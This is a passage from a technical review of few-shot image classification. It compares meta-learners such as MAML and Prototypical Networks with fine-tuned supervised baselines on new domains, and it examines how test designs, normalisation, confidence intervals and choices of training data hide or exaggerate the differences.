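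Raghu and colleagues found that MAML learned better features than an ordinary classifier, which seems to contradict the grid. With the cosine rule at 5-shot, MAML's features scored 61.5 per cent and the supervised ones 54.4. This apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues' four-layer baseline scored about the same as the supervised features until random changes to the training images raised its score by eight points.

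### How gradient-based and metric-based methods fail

If only the last layer changes, MAML works much like a metric-based method. Suppose that the last layer has no bias, that its weights start at zero, and that the inner loop takes one step of size $\alpha$ on the average softmax loss. With $N$ classes, every class starts with probability $1/N$, and the new weights for class $k$ are

$$w_k=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,(c_k-\bar c)$$

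where $c_k$ is the class's prototype and $\bar c$ is the mean of all the support features. The term $\bar c$ lowers or raises every class's score by the same amount, so the query goes to the class with the largest $c_k^\top f_\theta(x)$. This is the linear classifier of a Prototypical Network without its bias term.

However, MAML's last layer does not normally start at zero, and its leftover weights interfere with the prototypes. *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) shows that extra inner steps help offset this interference. In its experiments, first-order MAML learned more slowly with one inner step than with seven, but the number of steps did not affect learning speed when the last layer started each task at zero.

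Ye and Chao (2021), in *How to Train Your MAML to Excel in Few-Shot Classification*, found that ordinary MAML does best with 15 to 20 gradient steps to adapt to each task, though researchers usually train it with five or fewer. On tieredImageNet, raising the number of steps from 5 to 15 raised 1-shot accuracy from 59.1 to 65.7 per cent. Before the first step, MAML classifies at chance level even on its training classes, because shuffling the labels between tasks keeps the starting weights from tying a class to a particular label. Accuracy also depends on how the classes are numbered. A 5-way task has 120 possible numberings, and the best gave about 15 per cent higher accuracy than the worst on the same images. These tests started from weights pre-trained with supervised learning and stayed within one dataset, so the best number of steps may be different on images from a new domain.

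More steps at test time don't always help. When Miranda and colleagues took networks trained with one step and gave them up to 32 on new tasks, neither the features nor the error changed much. But Chen and colleagues saw MAML improve on birds when they raised the number of test-time steps to 100. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the kind of task, so we can't tell from them how much of MAML's weakness comes from stopping too early.

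MAML also depends on where it starts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MAML assumes the best weights for all tasks are close enough together to reach from one shared starting point in a few gradient steps. The best weights for telling birds apart may be much farther from a starting point chosen for miniImageNet. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) argues that MAML should always do at least as well as training without an inner loop, because its training objective matches the way researchers test it. That reasoning holds only if the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

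Prototypical Networks, by contrast, cannot recover a feature that their final layer has dropped, like the outline in the earlier example, however many support images they get. But they take no gradient step, so a wrong step size or too few steps can't hurt them, and a mislabelled or unusual support image can only shift a mean. In the grid, fine-tuning raises the Prototypical Network by 10.5 points and MAML by 13.5, though MAML's gain is partly due to its unfair normalisation. Both networks contain much more usable information than their own test-time procedures extract.

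### When fine-tuning pays off

How much fine-tuning helps depends on the number of support images and how unfamiliar they are. The table shows how many percentage points full fine-tuning gains over the nearest-mean rule for ResNet-12 networks trained on miniImageNet.

| Training | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | Nine datasets, 1-shot | Nine datasets, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
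| Prototypical Networks | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

Fine-tuning helps on new domains even with one example per class, contrary to the common expectation that updating millions of weights on five images must cause overfitting.

Luo and colleagues then varied the number of classes and examples per class for a single supervised network trained on miniImageNet. They tested it on ImageNet classes outside miniImageNet and on the line drawings of Quick Draw. On ImageNet, fine-tuning had no significant advantage at 1 or 5 shots but gained one as shots or ways increased. Its advantage was larger on Quick Draw. The total number of support images mattered more than how they were divided among classes. A 5-way 10-shot task and a 10-way 5-shot task both have 50 support images, and fine-tuning improved on the nearest-mean rule by about the same proportion in both.

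Classifiers that compare queries directly with support features did well at 1 and 5 shots but gained less from more examples. With fine-tuning, logistic regression and MetaOpt's classifier, error kept falling roughly as a power of the number of shots. Because logistic regression uses frozen features, its steady improvement suggests that a simple linear classifier can still separate many new classes, given enough examples.

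These results help to explain why methods that freeze the features do well on miniImageNet, while methods that update the network do well on Meta-Dataset and the benchmark of Guo and colleagues. A miniImageNet test task has 5 or 25 support images, and its classes look similar to the training classes. Tasks in Guo and colleagues' benchmark have 25, 100 or 250 support images, and Meta-Dataset's have between about 90 and 425 on average, depending on the source dataset. Luo and colleagues also measured task shift, based on how much the importance of each feature differs from the training tasks. It was 0.056 for miniImageNet, 0.150 for Traffic Signs and 0.205 for the skin lesions of ISIC.

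The original Meta-Dataset experiments found that fine-tuning overfitted badly when examples were scarce. Luo and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ. The original experiments gave each adaptation method a different network, so they did not compare adaptation alone. Earlier work also usually used one learning rate for the whole network, but the feature layers typically work best with a much smaller rate than the new last layer. Choosing the two rates separately improved fine-tuning considerably.

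### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning is slow. According to Luo and colleagues, the nearest-mean rule and logistic regression usually finish a task within a second, because each image passes through the network once. The cosine classifier and URL, which train one layer, take several seconds. Full fine-tuning and TSA take several minutes to several hours, depending on the size of the support set. MAML was designed to avoid this delay. In tests by Raghu and colleagues on a four-layer network, MAML adapted to a 5-way 5-shot task in 0.37 seconds and ANIL in 0.076 seconds.

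More recent work suggests that a better classifier on frozen features can replace some of this fine-tuning. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) trains a more elaborate classification head on the support set and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet and tested on an extended version of Meta-Dataset, this head was much more accurate than the usual classification heads. It was about as accurate as the best partial fine-tuning methods and needed much less computation, but partial fine-tuning is itself less accurate than full fine-tuning in most rows of the 2023 grid.

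## Which test designs hide the failure, and which exaggerate it?

Fine-tuning hardly helps on miniImageNet's novel classes but adds several points of accuracy on images from new domains, so a test within the training dataset misses much of the difference between a meta-learner and a fine-tuned baseline. How researchers choose the final weights, normalise the query images or average their results can also make a meta-learner's deficit look smaller or larger than it is.

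### Training in the domain of the test

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much of a meta-learner's accuracy comes from training in the domain of the test. Two of their eight datasets contain photographs (miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS), one contains medical scans, one musical notation, and four contain handwritten characters or historical symbols (Omniglot and collections of Greek, Egyptian and Korean text). Each dataset served as the target in turn. Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks classified its test classes under three conditions:

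- With in-domain pre-training, the network first trains on episodes from other classes of the target dataset.
- With out-of-domain pre-training, it trains on episodes from a different dataset, and the score is an average over the possible source datasets.
- With no pre-training, it learns only from the support set of each test episode.

The episodes had 5 or 20 classes, with 1, 5 or 10 examples per class. The team repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds and class splits. The table gives the accuracy gain over no pre-training, in percentage points.

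| Target | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over targets | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |

Accuracy without pre-training is the same in both columns, so the difference between them is the accuracy a network loses when its training images come from another domain. The target classes are also the same, so a hard target dataset can't produce this loss by itself. In-domain training and test classes never overlap, yet training in the same domain still adds almost ten points on average over training in another domain. Testing on new classes from the same dataset therefore hides a large part of the accuracy lost in a new domain.

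The drop is small on the two photograph datasets, where in-domain pre-training gains little. In-domain pre-training gains roughly 37 to 46 points on the music and character datasets, so there is more room for a drop there. As a share of the in-domain gain, the drop is 20 per cent on miniImageNet, 22 per cent on CIFAR-FS and 29 per cent on average, which is a much smaller contrast than 2 points against 10.

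The 9.66 figure is also rough. The paper gives average out-of-domain gains of 23.64 points for 5-way tasks and 10 points for 20-way tasks, which can't average to 23.75. An appendix gives 20.35 over all pairs of datasets and settings. In 20-way tasks on photographs, out-of-domain pre-training did worse than no pre-training.

An average over sources also hides how much the choice of source matters. In 20-way 5-shot tasks on Omniglot, in-domain pre-training gave 61.7 per cent accuracy and out-of-domain pre-training gave 53.8 on average, but individual out-of-domain sources ranged from 45.5 to 72.6. The best of them beat in-domain pre-training by 11 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues built a score that predicts the best source from properties such as dataset size and feature overlap. The source it picked was typically 1.37 points worse than the best one. However, they calibrated the score on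 gains measured with the same eight datasets, so it may do worse on a new target.

#### A decomposition of the risk

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain the loss with a relation that they adapt from the theory of domain adaptation. Let $R_{\text{src}}$ and $R_{\text{tgt}}$ be the expected query loss on source and target episodes for a network with weights $\theta$. Then roughly

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;R_{\text{src}}(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{disc}\big(f_\theta(P_{\text{src}}),f_\theta(P_{\text{tgt}})\big)+\lambda$$

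The first term is the network's error on its own training domain. The second measures how differently the features of source and target images are distributed, and the third, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single predictor for both domains. Two networks can solve their training episodes equally well and still differ on the target because one trained on images whose features resemble the target's. In-domain pre-training keeps the second term small.

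Fine-tuning on the support set should reduce the mismatch, and the results are consistent with this. Fine-tuning added 7.69 points on average after out-of-domain pre-training but only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training, where it lowered 1-shot accuracy by 0.45 points. In-domain tests therefore also hide the benefit of adapting to the support set.

The relation is a guide to what matters, not a proven bound, because the classical theory does not cover episodes with new classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues did not estimate the relation's terms separately, so their results agree with it only loosely. The relation would also apply to an ordinary classifier, so it can't explain why a meta-learner should lose more than a supervised baseline does.

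#### Limits of the experiment

Prototypical Networks transferred best of the three methods, gaining more than 30 points on several of the specialised datasets. This agrees with the test on birds by Chen and colleagues. But the ranking is based on gains, and a method that does badly without pre-training has more room to gain.

The networks were also weak. Their in-domain accuracy on Omniglot was 62.3 per cent in 5-way 1-shot tasks, while other teams' meta-learners score above 90. The team shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels so that one design could handle all the datasets, and pre-trained for 4,000 episodes, while Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 or more. Stronger training might change the size of the gaps, especially on photographs, which lose most of their detail at that resolution.

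All the pre-training in the paper used episodes, and "supervised" there means only that the episodes had class labels. Without an ordinary classifier for comparison, the experiment can't show whether a meta-learner's advantage over a supervised baseline depends on its training domain.

### Choosing the weights and the settings

During training, researchers save the network at intervals and keep the version that does best on validation classes. If those classes come from the training domain, that version may not be the best one for the target domain. Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, measured the resulting loss in accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks. They trained a four-layer network on each of six datasets and tested it on others, and also trained a ResNet-18 on miniImageNet and tested it on Omniglot. The table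 compares target accuracy at the stopping point chosen by validation with the best target accuracy at any point in training.

| Method | Four-layer, by validation | Four-layer, best | ResNet-18, by validation | ResNet-18, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.01 | 41.11 | 52.38 | 55.93 |
| Prototypical Networks | 36.87 | 38.13 | 61.36 | 66.86 |
| Matching Networks | 41.78 | 43.19 | 57.30 | 64.93 |

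Stopping training when accuracy peaks on the validation classes, rather than on the target, lowers target accuracy by one or two points for the small network and by 3.6 to 7.6 points for the larger one. Wherever Guiroy and colleagues plotted accuracy during training, target accuracy peaked no later than accuracy on the validation classes, so the networks kept specialising in the training domain after they had stopped improving on the target. The "best" columns slightly overstate performance because they pick the highest target score in hindsight.

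Guiroy and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs five unlabelled images from the target domain. It tracks the average size and spread of each layer's outputs for those images, and stops training when these measures begin to move in the opposite direction from the same measures for source images. On average, this recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

Using source-domain validation to decide when to stop training makes meta-learners look worse than they could be, but it is the realistic choice when nobody has labelled target images. Using labelled target classes instead, as Chen and colleagues did for their meta-learners in the test on birds, hides part of the problem. We don't know how this choice affects the gap between meta-learners and ordinary classifiers, because an ordinary classifier also has a best stopping point and Guiroy and colleagues did not train such a classifier.

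The accuracy of fine-tuned baselines also depends on the settings chosen at test time, which can exaggerate the meta-learner's deficit. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model pre-trained without labels, on 1-shot tasks from the satellite images of EuroSAT. The best learning rate for the feature layers varied 25-fold across ten tasks. Nine combinations of settings gave average accuracies between 42.5 and 71.0 per cent over 50 tasks.

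A researcher who uses extra labelled target images to pick the best fine-tuning settings gives the baseline an advantage that a real user with only five images would not have. A Prototypical Network has no settings to choose at test time, so it gets no such advantage. Luo and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings for their 2023 grid in roughly this way.

The 2026 study fine-tunes with many settings and combines the predictions, so it doesn't have to choose among them. This scored 70.7 per cent on EuroSAT, nearly as much as the best single combination of settings, and 63.3 per cent on Aircraft, where the best combination scored 61.9. The approach uses no extra labels, and a method that works only with carefully chosen settings scores worse under it.

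### Batch normalisation that uses the query images

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a group of images from each feature and divides by their spread, so researchers must choose which images form the group at test time. In *TaskNorm*, Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) compared the options for first-order MAML. The table gives its accuracy in two 5-way settings. The first three rows describe the same trained network, with the queries grouped differently.

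| Source of the mean and spread for queries | miniImageNet, 5-shot | Omniglot, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| All queries together | 59.7 | 98.4 |
| Each query alone | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| Queries of one class at a time | 27.2 | 21.6 |
| Running averages from training | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Support set only | 58.6 | 91.8 |
| Support set and the query itself (TaskNorm) | 58.7 | 94.4 |

Suppose one feature is near 0 for crabs and near 4 for vases, and normalisation subtracts the group's mean. In a balanced group the mean is about 2, so crabs end up near −2 and vases near +2, and a classifier can separate them. If all the queries are vases, the mean is about 4 and every vase ends up near 0, halfway between the two classes, so the classifier can no longer use this feature to identify them.

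The usual test set-up has an equal number of queries from every class and normalises them together, which gives MAML information about the other queries that many applications could not supply. A doctor with one new scan, for example, has no balanced group of unlabelled scans to go with it. This set-up may therefore hide a collapse in MAML's accuracy. Normalising with running averages from training reduces MAML to guessing, which would greatly exaggerate its weakness. Normalising by the support set uses no other queries and lowers the miniImageNet score by about one point.

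Prototypical Networks are much less sensitive to the choice of normalisation on Omniglot and miniImageNet, but it matters more on Meta-Dataset. Bronskill and colleagues trained Prototypical Networks on eight datasets and tested them on those and five held-out ones (Traffic Signs, MSCOCO, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Replacing running averages with TaskNorm raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points on the held-out datasets and 7.0 on the training datasets. A poor choice of normalisation lowered accuracy about equally in both groups, so it doesn't explain a drop that appears only on new domains. It could still distort a comparison with a baseline that uses a different kind of normalisation.

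Bronskill and colleagues recommend that researchers state when a method uses other queries to classify each one. Some do, such as Guo and colleagues, who list transductive fine-tuning separately from ordinary fine-tuning. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* presents queries singly in some conditions and in groups in others, which shows the effect of using other queries.

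### What a confidence interval covers

Few-shot papers usually report a mean over $T$ test episodes with a 95 per cent margin of

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes. With a $\sigma$ of 6.5 points, 600 episodes give a margin of 0.52 and 10,000 give 0.13. The margin can shrink as far as a researcher likes, even though the test images stay the same.

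*Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that few-shot evaluations can report misleadingly small margins of error because they reuse test images across episodes. The test part of Meta-Dataset's Textures has 840 images. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 episodes use each image about 70 times. Only about eight episodes fit if none share an image. Tested that way, a logistic regression on CLIP features scored 84.0 per cent with a margin of 4.50, against 79.6 with a margin of 0.52 by the usual method. The usual margin covers only repeats of the test on the same images, while the larger one covers repeats on new images of the same kind.

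Large datasets show the opposite pattern. On Quick Draw, which has 7.7 million test images, the margin of error fell from 0.66 to 0.36 because the dataset has enough images for far more than 600 separate episodes. Accuracy on Traffic Signs fell from 83.0 to 77.0 per cent, a drop much larger than either margin, so the two ways of building episodes probably produce different tasks.

Wide margins need not make a comparison hopeless. If two methods classify the same episodes, a hard episode usually lowers both scores, and the difference between them varies less than either score:

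$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on Traffic Signs. With equal variances, this makes the margin on the difference 43 per cent narrower when both methods are tested on the same episodes than when each has its own set. Across all their datasets, such paired tests settled 94 of 135 comparisons, against 57 when separate margins were compared. The verdict reversed once, on Traffic Signs, where a fine-tuned DINO network (DINOv2's predecessor) beat CLIP with the nearest-mean rule under the usual method but lost to it in the paired test.

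Pairing helps only if there are enough episodes. Luo and colleagues showed in 2026 that one fine-tuned model's accuracy on a single 1-shot EuroSAT task can fall below 50 per cent or exceed 80, depending on which images are in the support set. Tests of large pre-trained models often use only three such tasks.

Even a margin of error based on separate images covers only one trained network and one dataset. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues repeated the training five times, which addresses the reliance on one network, but addressing the reliance on one dataset requires more datasets.

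### Overlap between pre-training data and test classes

A test on new classes measures learning from few examples only if the model did not see those classes in training. Earlier exposure is a mild problem when a network trains from scratch on miniImageNet, but a severe one for a model such as CLIP, whose huge training set is undisclosed. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to remove CLIP's knowledge of the test classes after training. They shrank the weights that matter much more for those classes than for the knowledge the model should keep, then tested thirteen existing methods of adapting CLIP to a few labelled images.

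The average accuracy of CoOp, which learns the wording of the text prompt, fell from 71.4 to 15.3 per cent over seven datasets and several shot levels. The other twelve methods also fell, to between 4 and 22 per cent. Most of what these methods seemed to learn from the few examples was evidently already in the model.

The size of the collapse is probably exaggerated. Without any labelled examples, the altered model scored 0.035 per cent, which is worse than guessing on any dataset with fewer than about 2,800 classes. A model that had never seen the classes would sometimes guess right, so the procedure seems to have pushed the model away from the right answers. Kravets and colleagues also trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, with and without certain classes, and found a similar trend. This supports the direction of the result more than its size.

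None of the thirteen methods is an episodic meta-learner, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the gap between meta-learners and supervised baselines. The risk applies to both, though. If a meta-learner starts from an encoder already trained on data from the held-out domain, a good score on that domain may hide the failure the test was meant to find.

### Averages over few datasets

An average can be wrong because missing scores were counted as zero, as in MAML's published average on the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, or because a data-loading error inflated the scores on one dataset, as with Traffic Signs. A correct average can also mislead when it depends heavily on one or two datasets. On Meta-Dataset, with training on ImageNet only, the Finetune baseline beat Prototypical Networks by an average of 1.5 points over the nine held-out datasets. Without Traffic Signs, Prototypical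 Networks lead by 0.8 points, and without Aircraft as well, they lead by 3.1.

The choice of datasets thus decides which method wins. If we treat the nine datasets as a random sample of domains, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average difference is 7.8 points, compared with about one point for a single dataset. Researchers pick datasets that are available and interesting, so the calculation only roughly shows how little we can conclude from nine domains. Average ranks, which ignore the size of a lead, don't solve the problem.

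Some results survive this stricter test. In the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning all layers beat Prototypical Networks by an average of 7.4 points over the four datasets, and the same calculation gives a margin of error of 4.7 points. The margin is wide because there are only four datasets, but the interval still excludes zero, and fine-tuning led on every dataset.

### What a test has to report

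A lost advantage is a change in the difference between two methods, so a test needs four accuracies: those of the meta-learner $M$ and the supervised baseline $B$, each inside the training domain and on a held-out one. The loss of advantage is

$$(M_{\text{in}}-B_{\text{in}})-(M_{\text{out}}-B_{\text{out}})$$

For Prototypical Networks in the test on birds by Chen and colleagues, this is 3.79 − (−3.55), or 7.34 points. To make such a number meaningful, a study should report at least the following:

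- Accuracy in the training domain and on held-out domains, with the class split. With held-out accuracy alone, a reader can't tell a lost advantage from one that never existed. The split matters because "miniImageNet" does not always mean the same test. In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation*, the first 64 classes in order of WordNet identifier form the training set and the last 20 the test set. Related classes tend to have neighbouring identifiers, so this in-domain test is probably harder than the usual one.
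- The same backbone, image size and normalisation for both methods, and the same rule for choosing the final weights. Otherwise the difference may come from the network or from extra information about the target.
- A supervised baseline fine-tuned on the support set, with settings that don't depend on extra target labels. In the 2023 grid of Luo and colleagues, the Prototypical Network fell further behind on new domains when the supervised network was fully fine-tuned but not when it used the nearest-mean rule, so that frozen baseline would have hidden the failure.
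- Results for each domain, from paired episodes and more than one training run. An average can then be checked against its parts, and a reader with X-rays to classify can ignore the result on birds.

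## Do more training domains or different training restore the advantage?

If meta-learners do worse on new domains because their training tasks vary too little, training on more domains, more classes or artificially varied tasks should help. Training that preserves more information should help if their features lose what new classes need. A remedy restores the meta-learners' advantage only if it raises their accuracy on held-out domains by more than it raises a supervised baseline's. Several studies that propose remedies did not include that baseline.

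### One network for each training dataset

Li and colleagues trained eight ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers, one on each training dataset of Meta-Dataset, and tested each network on 13 datasets with the nearest-mean rule. The table's columns are the training datasets and its rows are the test datasets. No network trained on any of the datasets in the last five rows.

| Test dataset | ImageNet | Omniglot | Aircraft | Birds | Textures | Quick Draw | Fungi | Flowers |
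|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.8 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| Omniglot | 67.4 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| Aircraft | 49.5 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 31.4 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 24.6 |
| Birds | 71.2 | 13.0 | 19.9 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 42.8 | 28.9 |
| Textures | 73.0 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 42.2 | 54.9 | 38.6 | 54.1 | 42.3 |
| Quick Draw | 53.9 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 82.8 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
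| Fungi | 41.6 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 25.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 65.8 | 23.3 |
| Flowers | 87.0 | 23.8 | 45.5 | 62.9 | 44.4 | 33.4 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
| Traffic Signs | 47.4 | 15.1 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| MSCOCO | 53.5 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 25.7 |
| MNIST | 78.1 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 62.2 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.3 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
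| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 29.1 |

A network trained on another domain sometimes beats one trained on the test domain. On birds, textures and flowers, the ImageNet network beats the network trained on that dataset. ImageNet has 712 training classes, while the bird, texture and flower datasets have 140, 33 and 71. Even the mushroom network, with 994 classes, does slightly better on flowers than the flower network. But the aircraft network, with only 70 classes, beats the ImageNet network on aircraft by 36 points, because ImageNet's classes hardly separate one aircraft from another.

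On Traffic Signs, which resembles none of the training sets, the best of these ordinary classifiers gets 47.4 per cent and the other seven get between 15 and 39 per cent.

Li and colleagues also trained one classifier on all eight datasets together, with half of each batch from ImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 61.7 per cent on the five held-out datasets. Picking the best of the eight separate networks for each test dataset in hindsight gave an average of 61.9 per cent. Compared with those picks, joint training was three points better on MNIST, whose digits look like Omniglot's characters, and two points better on Traffic Signs, but about two points worse on each of the other three. Training on eight domains also improved Meta-Dataset's original meta-learners little on held-out datasets.

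*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that more training domains helped. Its meta-learners started from a network pre-trained to classify miniImageNet. One set trained only on miniImageNet episodes. Another also trained on three of four photograph collections (CUB, Cars, Places and Plantae) and was tested on the fourth. The extra domains raised average 5-shot accuracy by 4.8 points for the GNN and 2.7 for Relation Networks, but only 0.2 for Matching Networks. The largest gain was the GNN's on the bird photographs in CUB, from 62.3 to 69.3 per cent.

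The added collections are all photographs, and most require fine distinctions between species or car models, as the bird test does. This may be why they helped more on birds than Meta-Dataset's characters and drawings helped on road signs. Tseng and colleagues did not train a supervised baseline on the same four datasets, so the gains do not show whether the meta-learners caught up with one.

Guo and colleagues tested how much supervised networks gain from several training domains. They pre-trained five networks, one each on miniImageNet, CIFAR-100, textures, birds and a collection of 256 object classes. For each task, they used cross-validation on the support set to pick the most useful layers, then trained a linear classifier on the combined features. Compared with fine-tuning the miniImageNet network alone, this added 3.5 points on satellite images, 1.3 on crop diseases, 0.7 on skin lesions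 and 0.2 on X-rays, the domain least like the five training sets.

### More classes from the same dataset

Luo and colleagues varied the size of the training set by taking fewer ImageNet classes or fewer photographs of each class. They repeated each random selection five times and trained an ordinary classifier, a Prototypical Network and a self-supervised network on the selected images. They then used the nearest-mean rule to classify images from nine other Meta-Dataset sources.

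For the first two networks, extra photographs of the same classes soon stopped helping, while extra classes kept reducing the error. With $n$ training classes, the average error $E$ closely followed a power law:

$$E(n)=a\,n^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the training method. If $b$ were 0.2, for example, every doubling of the number of classes would cut the error by 13 per cent. On logarithmic scales the relationship is a straight line, and the correlation between the two logarithms was −0.999 for the ordinary classifier and −0.995 for the Prototypical Network. A smooth falling curve with few points can easily produce a correlation this high, so the fit is weak evidence of what happens beyond ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

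More classes help meta-learners on new domains, but they help the supervised network more. The supervised network's lead widened most clearly on aircraft, birds, fungi and flowers. Luo and colleagues suspect that episodic training falls behind on these datasets because each episode compares only a few classes.

On Omniglot's handwritten characters and ISIC's skin lesions, the error first fell and then rose as the training set grew. The researchers infer that a growing share of what a network learns from ImageNet does not suit characters or lesions. Greater variety in training might have been expected to help most on domains like these, which are far from ordinary photographs.

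### Varied tasks or relevant ones

Picking more dissimilar classes for each episode can also make a meta-learner's training tasks more varied without new data. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, compared eight ways of picking classes. They measured a task's diversity by the squared volume of the shape that its classes' feature vectors span. For two classes with feature vectors of length 1, this is the squared sine of the angle between them, which is 1 at a right angle and 0.03 at ten degrees.

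Kumar and colleagues trained six meta-learners, including Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks and MAML, with samplers that varied the diversity of training tasks. Two of the samplers favoured tasks with a large volume and were more than twelve times as diverse as uniform sampling, by a measure also based on volume. Four others, which repeated tasks or used only one task per batch, scored close to zero on that measure. On Omniglot and miniImageNet at 5-way 1-shot, no sampler beat uniform sampling by a significant margin. They concluded that extra diversity brings no benefit and that repeating a handful of tasks can work almost as well as constantly supplying new ones.

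Low diversity by this measure does not always mean few classes, so this does not necessarily contradict the power law. Two of the four low-diversity samplers draw a new task for every batch and so still cover all the training classes. Setlur, Li and Smith (2020) made a similar change in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?* by keeping the support sets fixed across training tasks, and this almost always improved accuracy.

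The evidence across domains is more mixed. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) tested ten task samplers, including with models trained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB. Uniform and high-diversity samplers usually did better than low-diversity ones. Neither result suggests that rearranging the classes of one dataset can replace classes it doesn't contain.

Similarity between the training and test tasks may matter more than diversity among the training tasks. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared uniform sampling with grouping training tasks by similarity and weighting each group equally. Accuracy improved when the sampling made the training tasks more like the test tasks, and diversity by itself was less important. The data were time series, so the result may not carry over to images.

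Lafargue, Bendou and colleagues (2024), in *Few and Fewer*, tested the same idea on images, with supervised networks. They trained a ResNet-12 on Meta-Dataset's 712 ImageNet training classes, then fine-tuned it on the 50 of those classes to which it gave the highest average probability across unlabelled images from the target domain. Finally, they classified the test images with the nearest-mean rule.

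The table shows the change in accuracy after fine-tuning, in percentage points. The last column uses Meta-Dataset's own episodes, which are larger and uneven.

| Test dataset | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | Meta-Dataset episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | +3.5 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Textures | +2.9 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Birds | +3.3 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| MSCOCO | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| Fungi | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
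| Flowers | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Aircraft | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Traffic Signs | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Choosing ImageNet classes to suit each task raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. For birds, the method could choose from about 50 relevant classes. For road signs, it gave the highest probability to nematodes, a kind of worm, and accuracy fell. Choosing classes generally helps only if ImageNet contains some that suit the task. Omniglot is an exception, since it gained the most even though ImageNet has no handwriting.

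Fine-tuning on the support set instead lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on average, although it raised 5-shot accuracy on Traffic Signs by 6.2 points. This conflicts with the large gains that Luo and colleagues found. The team used one learning rate for every task and reported that the result depended heavily on such settings, while Luo and colleagues tuned theirs on other classes of the test datasets.

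### Random changes to the features

Feature-wise transformation imitates new domains during training. Tseng and colleagues reasoned that a learned comparison, such as the relation module, overfits to the range of feature values that the training domain produces. They therefore added layers that randomly stretch and shift each channel of the feature maps:

$$\hat z_{c,h,w}=\gamma_c\,z_{c,h,w}+\beta_c,\qquad \gamma_c\sim N(1,\sigma_\gamma),\quad \beta_c\sim N(0,\sigma_\beta)$$

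Here $z_{c,h,w}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(h,w)$, and the second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. If a channel has the values 2 and 3 at two positions, drawing $\gamma_c=0.5$ and $\beta_c=1$ turns them into 2 and 2.5. The hand-set values give standard deviations of about 0.85 and 0.97, so the changes are large. The layers act only during training.

With ResNet-10 networks trained on miniImageNet, the layers changed 5-shot accuracy by the following numbers of points:

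| Method | miniImageNet | CUB | Cars | Places | Plantae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | +1.6 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | −4.8 |
| Relation Networks | +2.8 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| GNN | +1.1 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +1.3 |

Eleven of the twelve cross-domain results improved, and the average gain over all twelve was 1.7 points. Accuracy on miniImageNet's own novel classes rose by 1.8 points, so the layers improved the meta-learners in general and did not narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains.

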